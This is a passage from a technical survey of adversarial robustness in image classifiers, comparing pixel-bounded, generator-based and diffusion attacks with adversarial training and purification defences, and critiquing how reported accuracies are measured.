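The same network with standard training classifies 95.1% of these images correctly, while the adversarially trained version gets none right. The search therefore found errors specific to the network under attack, not images that are hard in general. The comparison between the two ResNets is the most informative. Adversarial training raised accuracy by one percentage point on the plain generated images and by eleven on those with noise, as one would expect if it mainly protects against pixel noise. The certified classifiers did worst on the plain images, but they were also less accurate from the start,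 so certification itself may not be the cause.

### Coarse and fine changes on ImageNet

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, attacked two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and two standard ones in the same way. They used BigGAN, a generator that builds an image in successive layers. Early layers mostly determine the shape and position of objects, and later ones add texture and edges. The attacker changes the activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next:

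$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here $g_i$ is layer $i$, $p_i$ is the attacker's change, and $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of each activation, so a change of 1 is a typical amount of variation. There may be no latent code that produces the resulting image, so the attack is not strictly on-manifold. In the last layers, the attack comes close to changing pixels directly.

For each generated image, Dunn and colleagues picked a wrong class at random and searched for a change that made the classifier output it. They limited the length of the change to 1 at first, then raised the limit by 3% plus 0.1 after every step until the attack worked. They left out images that the classifier misread before the attack, and images that a human judge did not assign to the intended class before or after it. The table gives the average length of the change, and a longer change means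 a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| ResNet-50, trained with an L2 limit | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| EfficientNet-B4, standard | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

Dunn and colleagues conclude that adversarial training against pixel changes is "not just unhelpful: it is *counterproductive*". The first-six column supports this, since fooling the standard ResNet-50 through coarse features takes a change about three times as large as fooling the version trained with the L-infinity limit. But the other columns favour adversarial training, by a wide margin for fine detail. An attacker who can use every layer needs a change about eight times as large to fool the robust versions of ResNet-50 as to fool the standard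 one.

The true advantage is probably smaller than eight times. Changes to only the middle six layers are also allowed when all layers can be changed, so the shortest sufficient change across all layers cannot be longer than the shortest in the middle six. Yet the average length for the L-infinity-trained network is 35 with all layers and 22 with the middle six. The search over all layers evidently missed shorter changes, although the human judge may also have removed different images in the two tests. Using 22 instead of 35 reduces the advantage to about five times.

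EfficientNet, a standard classifier, further complicates the case for adversarial training. It is as hard to fool as the robust networks when the attacker uses all layers, and fooling it through the first six layers alone takes a change about three times as long. The robust networks are harder to fool only when the attack changes fine detail. EfficientNet also classifies 85% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 55% to 58% for the two robust networks. Its architecture and training data differ from theirs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, but it shows that a classifier can match their all-layer result without it.

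To explain the first-six column, Dunn and colleagues suggest that standard classifiers rely heavily on texture and that adversarial training makes texture unreliable. The classifier would then rely more on coarse features such as shape and background, where it can still learn fragile correlations. In the worked example above, training removes the weights on the blank coordinates, and the classifier may then rely more on $v$. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for actual harm comes from one dataset and two robust networks with the same architecture. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, pixel-based adversarial training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes.

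### Diffusion attacks on robust and standard models

Three more recent tests measured how often diffusion attacks fool robust and standard ImageNet classifiers. One is *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that needs no gradients. The attack submits slightly different versions of the half-finished image to the classifier, up to 60 at each of six points in the process, and uses the returned probabilities to choose the next change. The table shows the percentage of images each attack turned into errors, except in the last two rows, which show the percentage misclassified after the attack.

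| Attack | Standard models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, as run by Huang and Tang | 94.2 (Inception-v3) | 30.8 (Inception-v3) |
| ScoreAdv, by Huang and Tang | 93.4 (Inception-v3) | 57.6 (Inception-v3) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 74.8 (average of nine) | 42.1 (vision transformer); 71.4 to 73.6 (three Inception-type networks) |
| Chen and colleagues, 60 queries per point | 78.7 (average of eleven) | 84.5 (average of four Inception-type networks) |

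Robust models lose less accuracy than standard models in some results but not in others. Huang and Tang report the clearest benefit. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of their diffusion attack by 36 percentage points and that of the pixel attack by 63.

That reading assumes that the attacker could compute gradients from the robust network, which Huang and Tang do not specify. If they instead made the images on the ordinary Inception-v3 and then tested them on the robust network, the result should be compared with those for other networks that the attacker could not access. Images made on Inception-v3 fooled nine other standard networks 49.8% of the time on average, so the robust network, at 57.6%, would have been easier to fool than the average standard one. The same would hold for projected gradient descent, which fooled the nine networks 18.9% of the time on average and the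 robust one 30.8% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues generated every adversarial image using a standard vision transformer, then tested the images on other networks, including a robust vision transformer. They also ran several older attacks for comparison.

| Attack | What it mainly changes | Standard models, average | Robust vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPGD-MI | Pixels, followed by diffusion | 44.1 | 19.7 |
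| tAdv | Texture | 24.5 | 11.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Diffusion latent, kept close to the test image | 74.8 | 42.1 |
| ACA | Diffusion latent, with larger changes to the picture | 58.7 | 51.1 |
| cAdv | Colour | 24.6 | 20.6 |
| NCF | Colour | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| SAE | Colour | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| ColorFool | Colour | 23.7 | 31.2 |

Adversarial training more than halved the success of the pixel and texture attacks. It made little difference to ACA, which was more successful than the attack by Jiang and colleagues on the robust network despite being weaker on standard ones. It gave no protection against three of the four colour attacks. A colour shift can move every pixel far beyond a typical L-infinity limit, so the training didn't cover such changes. The colour attacks make the kind of semantic changes that an on-manifold attack can make, although they don't use a generator.

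The choice of networks may explain some of the pattern. The robust network is a vision transformer, like the one Jiang and colleagues used to make the images, and errors often transfer more easily between similar designs. This similarity would make the robust network look worse than it is. It cannot explain why the robust network did so much better against pixel changes than against colour changes, because all eight attacks used the same network to make their images.

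The attack by Jiang and colleagues fooled the three Inception-type networks in the same test about as often as it fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 (74.8%). The three networks date from around 2017 and were trained on adversarial images made for other networks, a much weaker defence than the adversarial training behind current RobustBench entries.

Chen and colleagues used the same family of older networks, so their result is limited evidence about today's L-infinity defences. Under attack, the adversarially trained networks misclassified 84.5% of images, compared with 78.7% for the standard networks. This gap may not be due to adversarial training, because the robust networks also misclassified more images before the attack (16.8% compared with 10.6%), and the eleven standard networks include newer designs that were harder to fool.

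Comparing models with the same architecture reverses the order. A stronger version of Chen and colleagues' attack steers the diffusion model towards the classifier's second choice. It left the ordinary Inception-v3 with 6.1% accuracy and the three adversarially trained versions with between 6.6% and 8.7%. Adversarial training therefore helped a little, although this doesn't show in the averages.

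A diffusion attack on a standard classifier may succeed through pixel noise rather than semantic change. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier's gradient can produce almost the same picture as it would without guidance, plus a small perturbation. This is in effect an ordinary pixel attack, which adversarial training should be good at stopping. A robust model's lower failure rate would then be weak evidence of how it responds to semantic changes.

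To avoid this, Collins and colleagues average the gradient over transformed copies of the image, which weakens fine noise patterns. They also steer towards pictures that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. When Chen and colleagues ran this attack on their own set of networks, accuracy was 34.3% for the standard networks and 34.5% for the robust ones, so adversarial training barely helped. However, these old robust networks also gave little protection against the other diffusion attacks in the test, and a modern L-infinity defence might do better.

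None of the three tests covers a leading L-infinity defence under a strictly on-manifold attack with full access to gradients. The closest result is the CIFAR-10 comparison by Xiao and colleagues, in which pixel-based training raised accuracy under a latent attack by only five points. Together, the tests suggest that robust models usually lose somewhat less accuracy than standard ones, and that this benefit shrinks as attacks change fine detail less and colour and shape more.

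### What each percentage counts

The 88.8% reported by Song and colleagues is not comparable with a robust accuracy or with the certified bound of 5.8%, because they measure different things. An L-infinity attacker has to succeed around each test image, and each failure counts in the classifier's favour. Song and colleagues' attacker can draw a new starting code after every failure, and the score does not count the failures.

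An L-infinity attacker would look just as successful if it could also try any training image and discard the ones that don't work. Kolter and Wong's classifier has no certificate for 5.8% of images. If all of these can be fooled, the attacker needs to try about $1/0.058 \approx 17$ images on average to find one. Every image it keeps would then fool the classifier, and nearly all would still show the right digit. The success rate would be close to 100%, even though every certificate holds. The same search would take about ten tries against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, where the pixel attack works on 10.4% of images, and about four against the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, which has 73.71% robust accuracy.

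This does not make Song and colleagues' finding trivial, since their search may have worked from almost every starting code. But to get a figure comparable with robust accuracy, they would need to fix the set of starting codes and count every code, whether or not the attack succeeds.

Dunn and colleagues record how hard each image was to attack, but only for images the classifier initially got right. Robust classifiers make more mistakes on natural images. If they also misclassify more of the generated ones, the remaining images may be easier to classify, which would make the robust classifiers look better than they are.

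Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, propose a more careful count for attacks that start from a text prompt. For each attacked image, the generator also produces a closely related companion image without an attack. Their relative success rate is

$$\frac{\text{number of pairs with the companion right and the attacked image wrong}}{\text{number of pairs with the companion right}}$$

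An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. When Hu and colleagues made attack images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on several networks, the average accuracy was 15.1%. That implies an 85% success rate, but the relative rate was 62.0% because the networks also misclassified many of the unattacked companion images. When they ran the attack with coarser classes, so that calling a great white shark a tiger shark no longer counted as an error, the relative rate fell to 47.9%.

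The tests by Jiang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring robust accuracy, because they start from 1,000 fixed ImageNet photographs and count all of them. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the ten standard networks misclassified 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.6% after the fine-tuned diffusion model had processed them without an attack. The generator alone therefore adds few errors, and the attack's search accounts for nearly all of them.

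These success rates still differ from robust accuracy in two ways, which have opposite effects. An attack made on one network and tested on another gets no feedback from its target, so it understates what an attacker with full access could do. The success rates also include images that people might no longer assign to the original class, whereas a tight pixel limit normally preserves the label. *SCOOTER* collected 17,300 human ratings of images from six unrestricted attacks, but those images were made to fool a ResNet-50. If robust networks force attackers to make larger changes, more of the apparent successes against them could be invalid.

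### Which attackers a pixel limit binds

Song and colleagues rightly accept that their result does not break the certified defences, because it uses a different threat model. Kolter and Wong's proof covers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and it still holds. The disagreement is over whether anyone trying to fool a classifier would keep to that limit.

Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. Earlier research imagined an attacker who puts stickers or graffiti on an existing sign, but an attacker could also make a new sign, choosing a different font or size that the classifier misreads. Drivers would still see a stop sign, and there would be no original to measure the change against.

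Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make the objection more general. They sort attackers by the inputs each can submit, from only imperceptible changes to a given input to anything at all. A person unlocking a stolen phone can show it any image. A spammer has to get a message across but can word or draw it in any way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the attacker needed the change to be imperceptible. They note that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could simply knock the sign over.

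The same objection applies to on-manifold attacks. Someone who can submit any recognisable picture has no reason to stay within a latent budget or to use only the outputs of one generator. They may not need to search at all, since Kolter and Wong's classifier misclassifies 1.8% of ordinary test digits, and trying about 56 of them would turn up one error on average. Dunn and colleagues present their method as a test of how classifiers cope with unfamiliar images. They doubt that an attacker could get such an image to a deployed classifier without write access to its inputs, and an attacker with that access could usually add pixel noise too.

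Neither limit, then, describes what most real attackers can do. But the L-infinity score still says something about an attacker with more freedom. If a set of allowed changes $S$ includes everything within $\varepsilon$ of the original, then

$$\text{robust accuracy under } S \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under the L-infinity limit}$$

because the attacker can always fall back on pixel noise. A classifier that fails at 8/255 will therefore also fail against anyone who can edit the file freely. A good L-infinity score gives no assurance in the other direction, as classifier B in the worked example showed. The inequality also does not apply to a strict on-manifold attacker, who cannot add arbitrary noise.

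There are also cases in which an L-infinity score is the right measure in itself:

- **The inputs have a known tolerance.** If each reading from a sensor can be off by at most epsilon, an engineer needs to know whether any combination of such errors could change the answer. An L-infinity certificate settles exactly that.
- **Someone compares the file with the original.** A person who tampers with a stored medical scan may have to keep every pixel close to its old value, because a simple automatic comparison would reveal anything larger.
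- **The aim is to compare training methods.** Adversarial training sets out to solve a specific optimisation problem, and robust accuracy under the same limit shows how well a method solves it.

In the first two cases, epsilon should come from the sensor or the comparison, and it need not be 8/255. A system that reads signs, products or documents made by strangers has no such tolerance for setting epsilon, and a high L-infinity score is weak evidence that the system will read them correctly.

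## Defences that use a model of the manifold

Adversarial training within an L-infinity limit never adds images of rotated or recoloured objects. A defender with a generative model can add such images to training by adversarially perturbing the latent code, as an on-manifold attacker does. The defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and use the generator to reconstruct each image before classification, a method called purification.

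### Training on pixels, latent codes or both

Reconstruction errors make it hard to compare pixel training with latent training on ordinary photographs. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the problem by making the reconstructions the dataset. They took 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ImageNet, sorted into ten broad classes, and trained a StyleGAN on the training images. This generator turns a style code $w$ into an image $g(w)$. For each photograph $x$ they searched for the code

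$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathrm{LPIPS}(g(w), x) + \|g(w) - x\|_1$$

LPIPS measures the distance between two images in a neural network's internal activations, and this distance matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The second term adds up the pixel differences. The images $g(w^{*})$ form the On-Manifold ImageNet dataset, in which every image has a known code and lies exactly on the learned manifold.

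"Exactly" refers to the generator's manifold, though, not the manifold of natural images. In the conference version, Lin and colleagues use StyleGAN's extended latent space, which gives each layer of the generator its own style code. This makes photographs easier to reproduce, but it also allows combinations of codes that StyleGAN would never produce from a single random input.

All the classifiers are ResNet-50 networks. The pixel attack may change each colour value by up to 4/255, and the latent attack may change each coordinate of the style code by up to 0.02. Both use projected gradient descent, usually with five steps during training and always with 50 in the test. The combined method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two worst-case losses:

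$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty < \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty < \eta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i + \lambda)), y_i\big) \Big\}$$

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
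| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

The ranking reverses between the last two columns. Pixel training ranks first under the pixel attack, but falls behind every classifier trained with latent attacks under the latent attack. A benchmark with only a pixel attack would score five-step latent training at 0.25%, barely above no defence, even though this training gives the best result under the latent attack. Classifiers A and B in the worked example showed the same reversal.

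Some robustness carries over from pixels to latent codes. Pixel training raised accuracy under the latent attack by seven percentage points, close to the five points that Xiao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But the latent attack defeated the pixel-trained classifier on about nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly. Latent training raised accuracy under the pixel attack by at most a quarter of a point.

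Training on both attacks lowered pixel robustness by one point compared with pixel training, and latent robustness by seven points compared with five-step latent training. The size of these losses depends on the training method. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and the attacked image. Pixel-only TRADES scored 46.06% under the pixel attack and 8.92% under the latent one. Adding latent attacks changed these scores to 42.57% and 26.82%, and the second score is close to that of the classifier trained only on latent attacks.

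The accuracies on unaltered images don't show whether latent training improves on ordinary training with real photographs, because every classifier in the table learned from reconstructions. On the original photographs, the normally trained classifier dropped from 74.72% to 67.21%, probably because it had learned to use quirks of the generator. One-step latent training scored 79.15% on the photographs and pixel training 71.08%. The right baseline would be a network trained normally on the photographs themselves, which would probably beat 67.21%. The experiment shows only that latent training makes a classifier less dependent on the generator's quirks.

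### Fog, snow and other unseen attacks

The latent attack in the test used the same StyleGAN as latent training. To see whether the benefit extends beyond that generator, Lin and colleagues ran attacks that none of the classifiers had been trained on. These attacks optimise a layer of fog or snow, an elastic distortion, a fine striped texture (Gabor noise) or the errors of JPEG compression. The table also includes an L2 attack. The normally trained classifier scored below 2% under all of them.

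| Unseen attack | Pixel training | Latent training, five steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19.76 | 22.39 | 31.78 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 28.38 | 51.19 |
| Elastic distortion | 50.32 | 48.74 | 56.09 |
| Gabor noise | 50.43 | 5.19 | 51.61 |
| JPEG errors | 10.23 | 0.49 | 14.31 |
| L2 | 41.98 | 5.92 | 51.36 |

Latent training alone protects well against elastic distortion and gives some protection against fog and snow, which alter large parts of the picture. It does little against Gabor noise, JPEG errors and L2 changes, which consist mainly of fine detail. Of the attacks in the table, it beats pixel training only against fog.

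Combined training has the best score in every row, but it is also 4.65 points more accurate than pixel training on unaltered images. Counting only the images each classifier got right before the attack removes that advantage. The share still classified correctly under fog rises from 27% with pixel training to 41% with combined training, and under the L2 attack from 57% to 66%. It rises only from 63% to 66% under snow, and falls from 69% to 66% under Gabor noise. The gains are also uneven in the TRADES versions, where adding latent attacks raised accuracy under fog from 18.14% to 30.64% but slightly lowered it under snow and Gabor noise.

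The improvement under fog also appears on the original photographs, where combined training scored 36.25% and pixel training 23.28%. It therefore isn't limited to pictures that StyleGAN produced. (An L1 attack appears in the results as well, but four of its five scores on photographs match those on reconstructions to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error.)

### Generative and perceptual adversarial training

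Finding a latent code for every training photograph takes a lot of computation. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, skip this step and attack randomly generated images. Their StyleGAN has style variables, which control viewpoint, objects and colours, and noise variables, which control fine detail. At each step, the attacker moves both kinds of variable towards the class with the lowest score:

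$$s \leftarrow s - 0.004\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s} L(f(g(s,n)), y_{\text{low}})\big), \qquad n \leftarrow n - 0.2\;\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{n} L(f(g(s,n)), y_{\text{low}})\big)$$

Here $s$ stands for the style variables, $n$ for the noise variables and $y_{\text{low}}$ for the lowest-scoring class. Poursaeed and colleagues set no explicit latent budget, but they use only attacked images that fool the classifier within ten steps, which keeps each style variable within 0.04 of its starting value. They attack different groups of layers separately to get both coarse and fine changes, and train on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images.

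They compared the resulting classifier with several others, including one that used perceptual adversarial training, a method by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi. Perceptual training needs no generator. Its attacker may change the pixels in any way that keeps the image within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by a neural network:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

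where $\phi(x)$ contains the network's rescaled activations on image $x$. This is the LPIPS idea used as a limit. It allows a slight shift of an edge, which the L-infinity limit rules out, but nothing keeps the attacked image on a manifold.

The test used LSUN, a dataset of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, with ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Unaltered | StyleGAN attack | Pixel attack | Spatial distortion | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
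|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |
| Pixel attacks | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| AdvProp (pixel attacks) | 89.4 | 7.8 | 57.6 | 6.0 | 38.5 | 3.5 |
| Spatial distortion | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |

Training on pixel attacks again gives little protection against attacks made with a generator, and lower accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain this. AdvProp, which normalises clean and attacked images separately, matches generative training on unaltered images but scores only 7.8% under the StyleGAN attack. Training on one narrow semantic change doesn't help much either. The classifier trained on recolouring gets almost no images right under spatial distortion.

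Generative training gave 39.4% under the pixel attack, whereas latent training gave 0.25% in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. The noise variables are a likely reason for the difference, since changing them alters fine detail across the whole picture. The datasets and attacks also differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the noise variables.

Poursaeed and colleagues report higher average accuracy on unseen attacks for generative training (42.1%) than for perceptual training (36.5%). Each average leaves out the attack that the method trained on, so the two cover different attacks. On the three attacks that neither method trained on (pixel changes, spatial distortion and recolouring), generative training averages 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%. Perceptual training has lower accuracy on unaltered images, 72.4% against 89.5%, but keeps a larger share of it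 under these three attacks, roughly 59% against 52%.

The 78.4% under the StyleGAN attack is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether Poursaeed and colleagues ran a new attack on each defended classifier. The attack stops only when it has fooled the network, so the original network scores 0.0% on the attacked images. If they reused those images to test the defended classifiers, a new search would probably lower the 78.4% considerably. Wrong labels are a smaller concern, since most crowd workers gave the intended label for 99.2% of 4,800 attacked images.

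The quality of the attacked images also seems to affect how well a classifier trained on them handles unaltered images. Generative training raised accuracy on unaltered LSUN images from 88.9% to 89.5%. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained instead on images from the attack by Song and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets. They attribute the drop partly to lower image quality, because Song's attack requires two classifiers to disagree about each image.

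### Whether one classifier can resist both

Training on both attacks cost Lin and colleagues little pixel robustness. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, argue that some conflict is unavoidable when the semantic change is one of colour. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To tell classes apart, the classifier needs a gradient with at least a certain component $C$ along some direction $u$. The shortest gradient that achieves this has length

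$$\frac{C}{\|u\|}$$

To resist small colour changes, the gradient must also be perpendicular to the set $V$ of directions in which colour can vary. The shortest gradient then has length

$$\frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)}$$

If distances are L2 and $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $V$, the second length is $1/\sin\theta$ times the first. At an angle of 30 degrees, the gradient has to be twice as long. With a longer gradient, a small pixel change can raise the loss further, so making the model robust to colour makes it less robust to pixel noise.

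The disadvantage disappears when $u$ is perpendicular to $V$, as in the worked example, where class and colour are separate coordinates. The argument therefore applies where colour gives some information about the class, as it does for ripe and unripe fruit. Xie and colleagues assume such an overlap. Their proof covers only norms strictly between L1 and L-infinity, although the same reasoning probably applies to the L-infinity limit.

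This defence uses different parts of the network for different attacks. Pixel attacks mostly change fine detail (high spatial frequencies), while colour attacks shift whole regions (low frequencies). A small classifier predicts which of six groups of attack may have altered the image. The main network then filters the image's frequencies to suit that group and sends the result through the layers trained for it.

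The table gives some of the results for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. All the methods trained on every attack shown, except PUAT, which trains on images from its own generator.

| Method | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | Colour | Spatial distortion | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the losses | 92.1 | 19.5 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 69.0 |
| MNG | 82.8 | 39.9 | 47.7 | 20.4 | 51.1 |
| PUAT | 79.3 | 25.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 31.5 |
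| Xie and colleagues | 93.5 | 33.3 | 67.5 | 41.1 | 75.3 |

The method by Xie and colleagues has the best balance, but it scores 33.3% under the L-infinity attack, below the 44.04% that the early RobustBench entry from Mądry and colleagues scored against the stronger AutoAttack. PUAT's 1.2% under the colour attack suggests a general limit of training on a generator's images, which protects against the changes that the attack on that generator finds. These may not include a shift in colour.

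The selection step needs careful testing because it has no gradient. Xie and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation during their attacks. On CIFAR-100, they also tried an attack designed to mislead the selection and the classification together. Under the L-infinity version of this attack, the selection almost always chose the wrong group, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They explain that changing the frequencies enough to mislead the selection also weakens the attack. That may be true, but an attacker could instead fix the group in advance, attack each set of layers separately and keep any image that fools the full system. The 33.3% remains an upper bound until someone has tried this.

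### Manifold defences with only pixel tests

A method may use a manifold in training without becoming robust to on-manifold attacks. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, deal with datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. They keep the L-infinity limit of 8/255 and change what the training attack looks for:

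$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) - \lambda\, \min_z \|\phi(x+\delta) - G_y(z)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ gives the classifier's internal features, and $G_y$ generates features of class $y$ rather than images. The penalty steers the attack towards pixel changes that keep the image's features close to those of class $y$. A second component spreads the classes evenly in feature space.

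Xian and colleagues tested the method on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.6%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. The manifold penalty alone raised accuracy from a baseline of 25.9% to 27.6%, and the even spacing alone raised it to 28.6%. The penalty helped the rare classes more, raising their accuracy from 12.1% to 15.8%.

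The published formula for training the generators raises a doubt about the word "manifold". It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|G_y(z) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

with the code $z$ drawn independently of the image $x$. The best solution is then to output the average feature vector of the class for every code. If Xian and colleagues trained the generators exactly this way, each manifold would shrink towards a single point, and the penalty would simply keep attacked images near the class average. That could still help rare classes, but it would not model how images of a class vary. All the reported attacks also stay within the pixel limit, so the 34.6% is no evidence about changes of pose or colour.

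Huang and colleagues use a diffusion model's internal features to guide adversarial training. They add a little noise to an unaltered training image, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record the activations in the middle of the network. The classifier receives the attacked version of the same image. Training minimises the usual loss plus a term that is lower when the classifier's features, after a small adapter network, point in the same direction as the diffusion model's.

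The gains are small but consistent. A vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images improved from 71.31% to 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 94.35% to 95.13% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt network improved from 54.34% to 56.42% at 4/255. It gained about twice as much, from 43.54% to 47.64%, under an L2 attack not used in its training. This suggests the diffusion features help somewhat beyond the perturbation limit used in training, although an L2 attack still makes small pixel changes rather than semantic ones.

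The way the diffusion model learns appears to matter. In one setting, Huang and colleagues measured 64.09% accuracy under AutoAttack with guiding features from the diffusion model and 63.35% with no guidance. Accuracy fell to 62.62% when they took the features from an ordinary classifier trained on equally noisy images.

### Redrawing the input before classification

Purification does not require anyone to retrain the classifier. Researchers first tried it with GANs and other generators, and now mostly use diffusion models, as *NADD* (2026) recounts. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, describe the standard procedure. It starts by adding noise to the attacked image $x + \delta$:

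$$x_{t^{*}} = \sqrt{\sigma}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-\sigma}\; n$$

The random noise $n$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1. A pixel change of 8/255 of the range is then about 0.06, roughly a fifth of the added noise's standard deviation of 0.32. The diffusion model can hardly distinguish the attack from the noise, so it replaces both with typical natural detail. If the attacker instead shifts the colour of a 1,000-pixel object by 0.3, the noise averages out to about 0.01 over the object, so the shift remains easy to detect and the model redraws the object in its new colour.

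More noise would remove larger changes, but also what makes the picture a dog rather than a fox. *NADD* uses higher noise levels with a correction step to counter this problem. Purification moves an image towards the manifold the diffusion model has learned. This can remove the part of a change that is perpendicular to the manifold, but an on-manifold attack moves the image along it. If the attacker used a similar diffusion model, the attacked image is already close to something the purifier could have produced.

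Collins and colleagues similarly note that misclassified natural photographs contain no added perturbation for a defence to remove. But some diffusion attacks in effect add only pixel noise, and purification should work much better against these than against attacks that change the object itself.

A diffusion attack could even succeed more often after purification than before it. Let $s$ be the attack's success rate without the purifier, $r$ the share of successes that purification repairs, and $e$ the share of failed attacks that it turns into errors. The new success rate is

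$$s' = s(1-r) + (1-s)\,e$$

The same purifier can look excellent in a test with one attack and harmful in a test with another. If an attack fools the classifier on 30% of images, and purification corrects 10% of these errors but causes errors on 15% of the other images, the attack's success rate rises to 37.5%. If a pixel attack fools the classifier on 95% of images, and purification corrects 80% of these errors, the success rate falls to about 20%.

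The value of $e$ is unlikely to be zero. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers visibly changed even unattacked images and rarely restored attacked images to the originals. Mostly they smoothed the effect of the attack into a consistent direction. An evaluator should therefore purify the unattacked images too, and count the errors on them, before attributing errors after purification to the attack.

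Even the protection against pixel noise is easy to overestimate. BPDA, a common shortcut in testing, computes the attacker's gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works for blurring and compression but much less well for diffusion models, because they change the image too much. The attack then fails because its gradient is poor, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

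*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much a purifier's measured accuracy can depend on the attack. Accuracy was 69% under an attack that used another network to approximate the purifier's gradients. A second, much more computationally intensive attack ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on 64 images that the system had classified correctly, and worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%, or nine images. This attack took two A100 graphics processors two days. At that rate, a test on 1,000 images would take one processor about two months. Frozen diffusion features are similarly fragile as a defence. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy drops from 46.0% to 17.3% when the attacker averages over the defence's randomness.

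Dai and colleagues say that existing purification methods do poorly against unrestricted attacks, and propose a method meant to stop both unrestricted and norm-bounded attacks. It blurs the image slightly to remove fine detail, then restores sharpness with a diffusion model trained to enlarge low-resolution pictures. They argue that both kinds of adversarial example usually lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, so a small change to the pixels is often enough to restore the correct answer. Against AutoAttack at 8/255 on ImageNet, rounding the colour values to whole numbers brought accuracy back to 38.25%, and the blur alone brought it to 55.85%.

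Those figures support the argument when an attack stops as soon as the label changes. But an attacker who expects the blur can keep going until the classifier is confidently wrong, or include the blur in the search. A change of shape or colour that survives blurring would also survive the sharpening, because the method is designed to preserve the overall shapes in the picture.

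## Whether the attacked image is still valid

Every accuracy so far counts an attacked image as an error if the classifier doesn't give it the original label. That is fair only if the original label still fits the image, which neither a pixel limit nor a latent budget guarantees. The studies that asked people to judge the images found problems with both L-infinity attacks and attacks that use a generator.

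### Three separate requirements

Words such as "natural" and "imperceptible" can refer to three different requirements. People should still give the attacked image its original label. They should not notice the alteration. The image should also be plausible, meaning it could have come from the same source as the ordinary test images.

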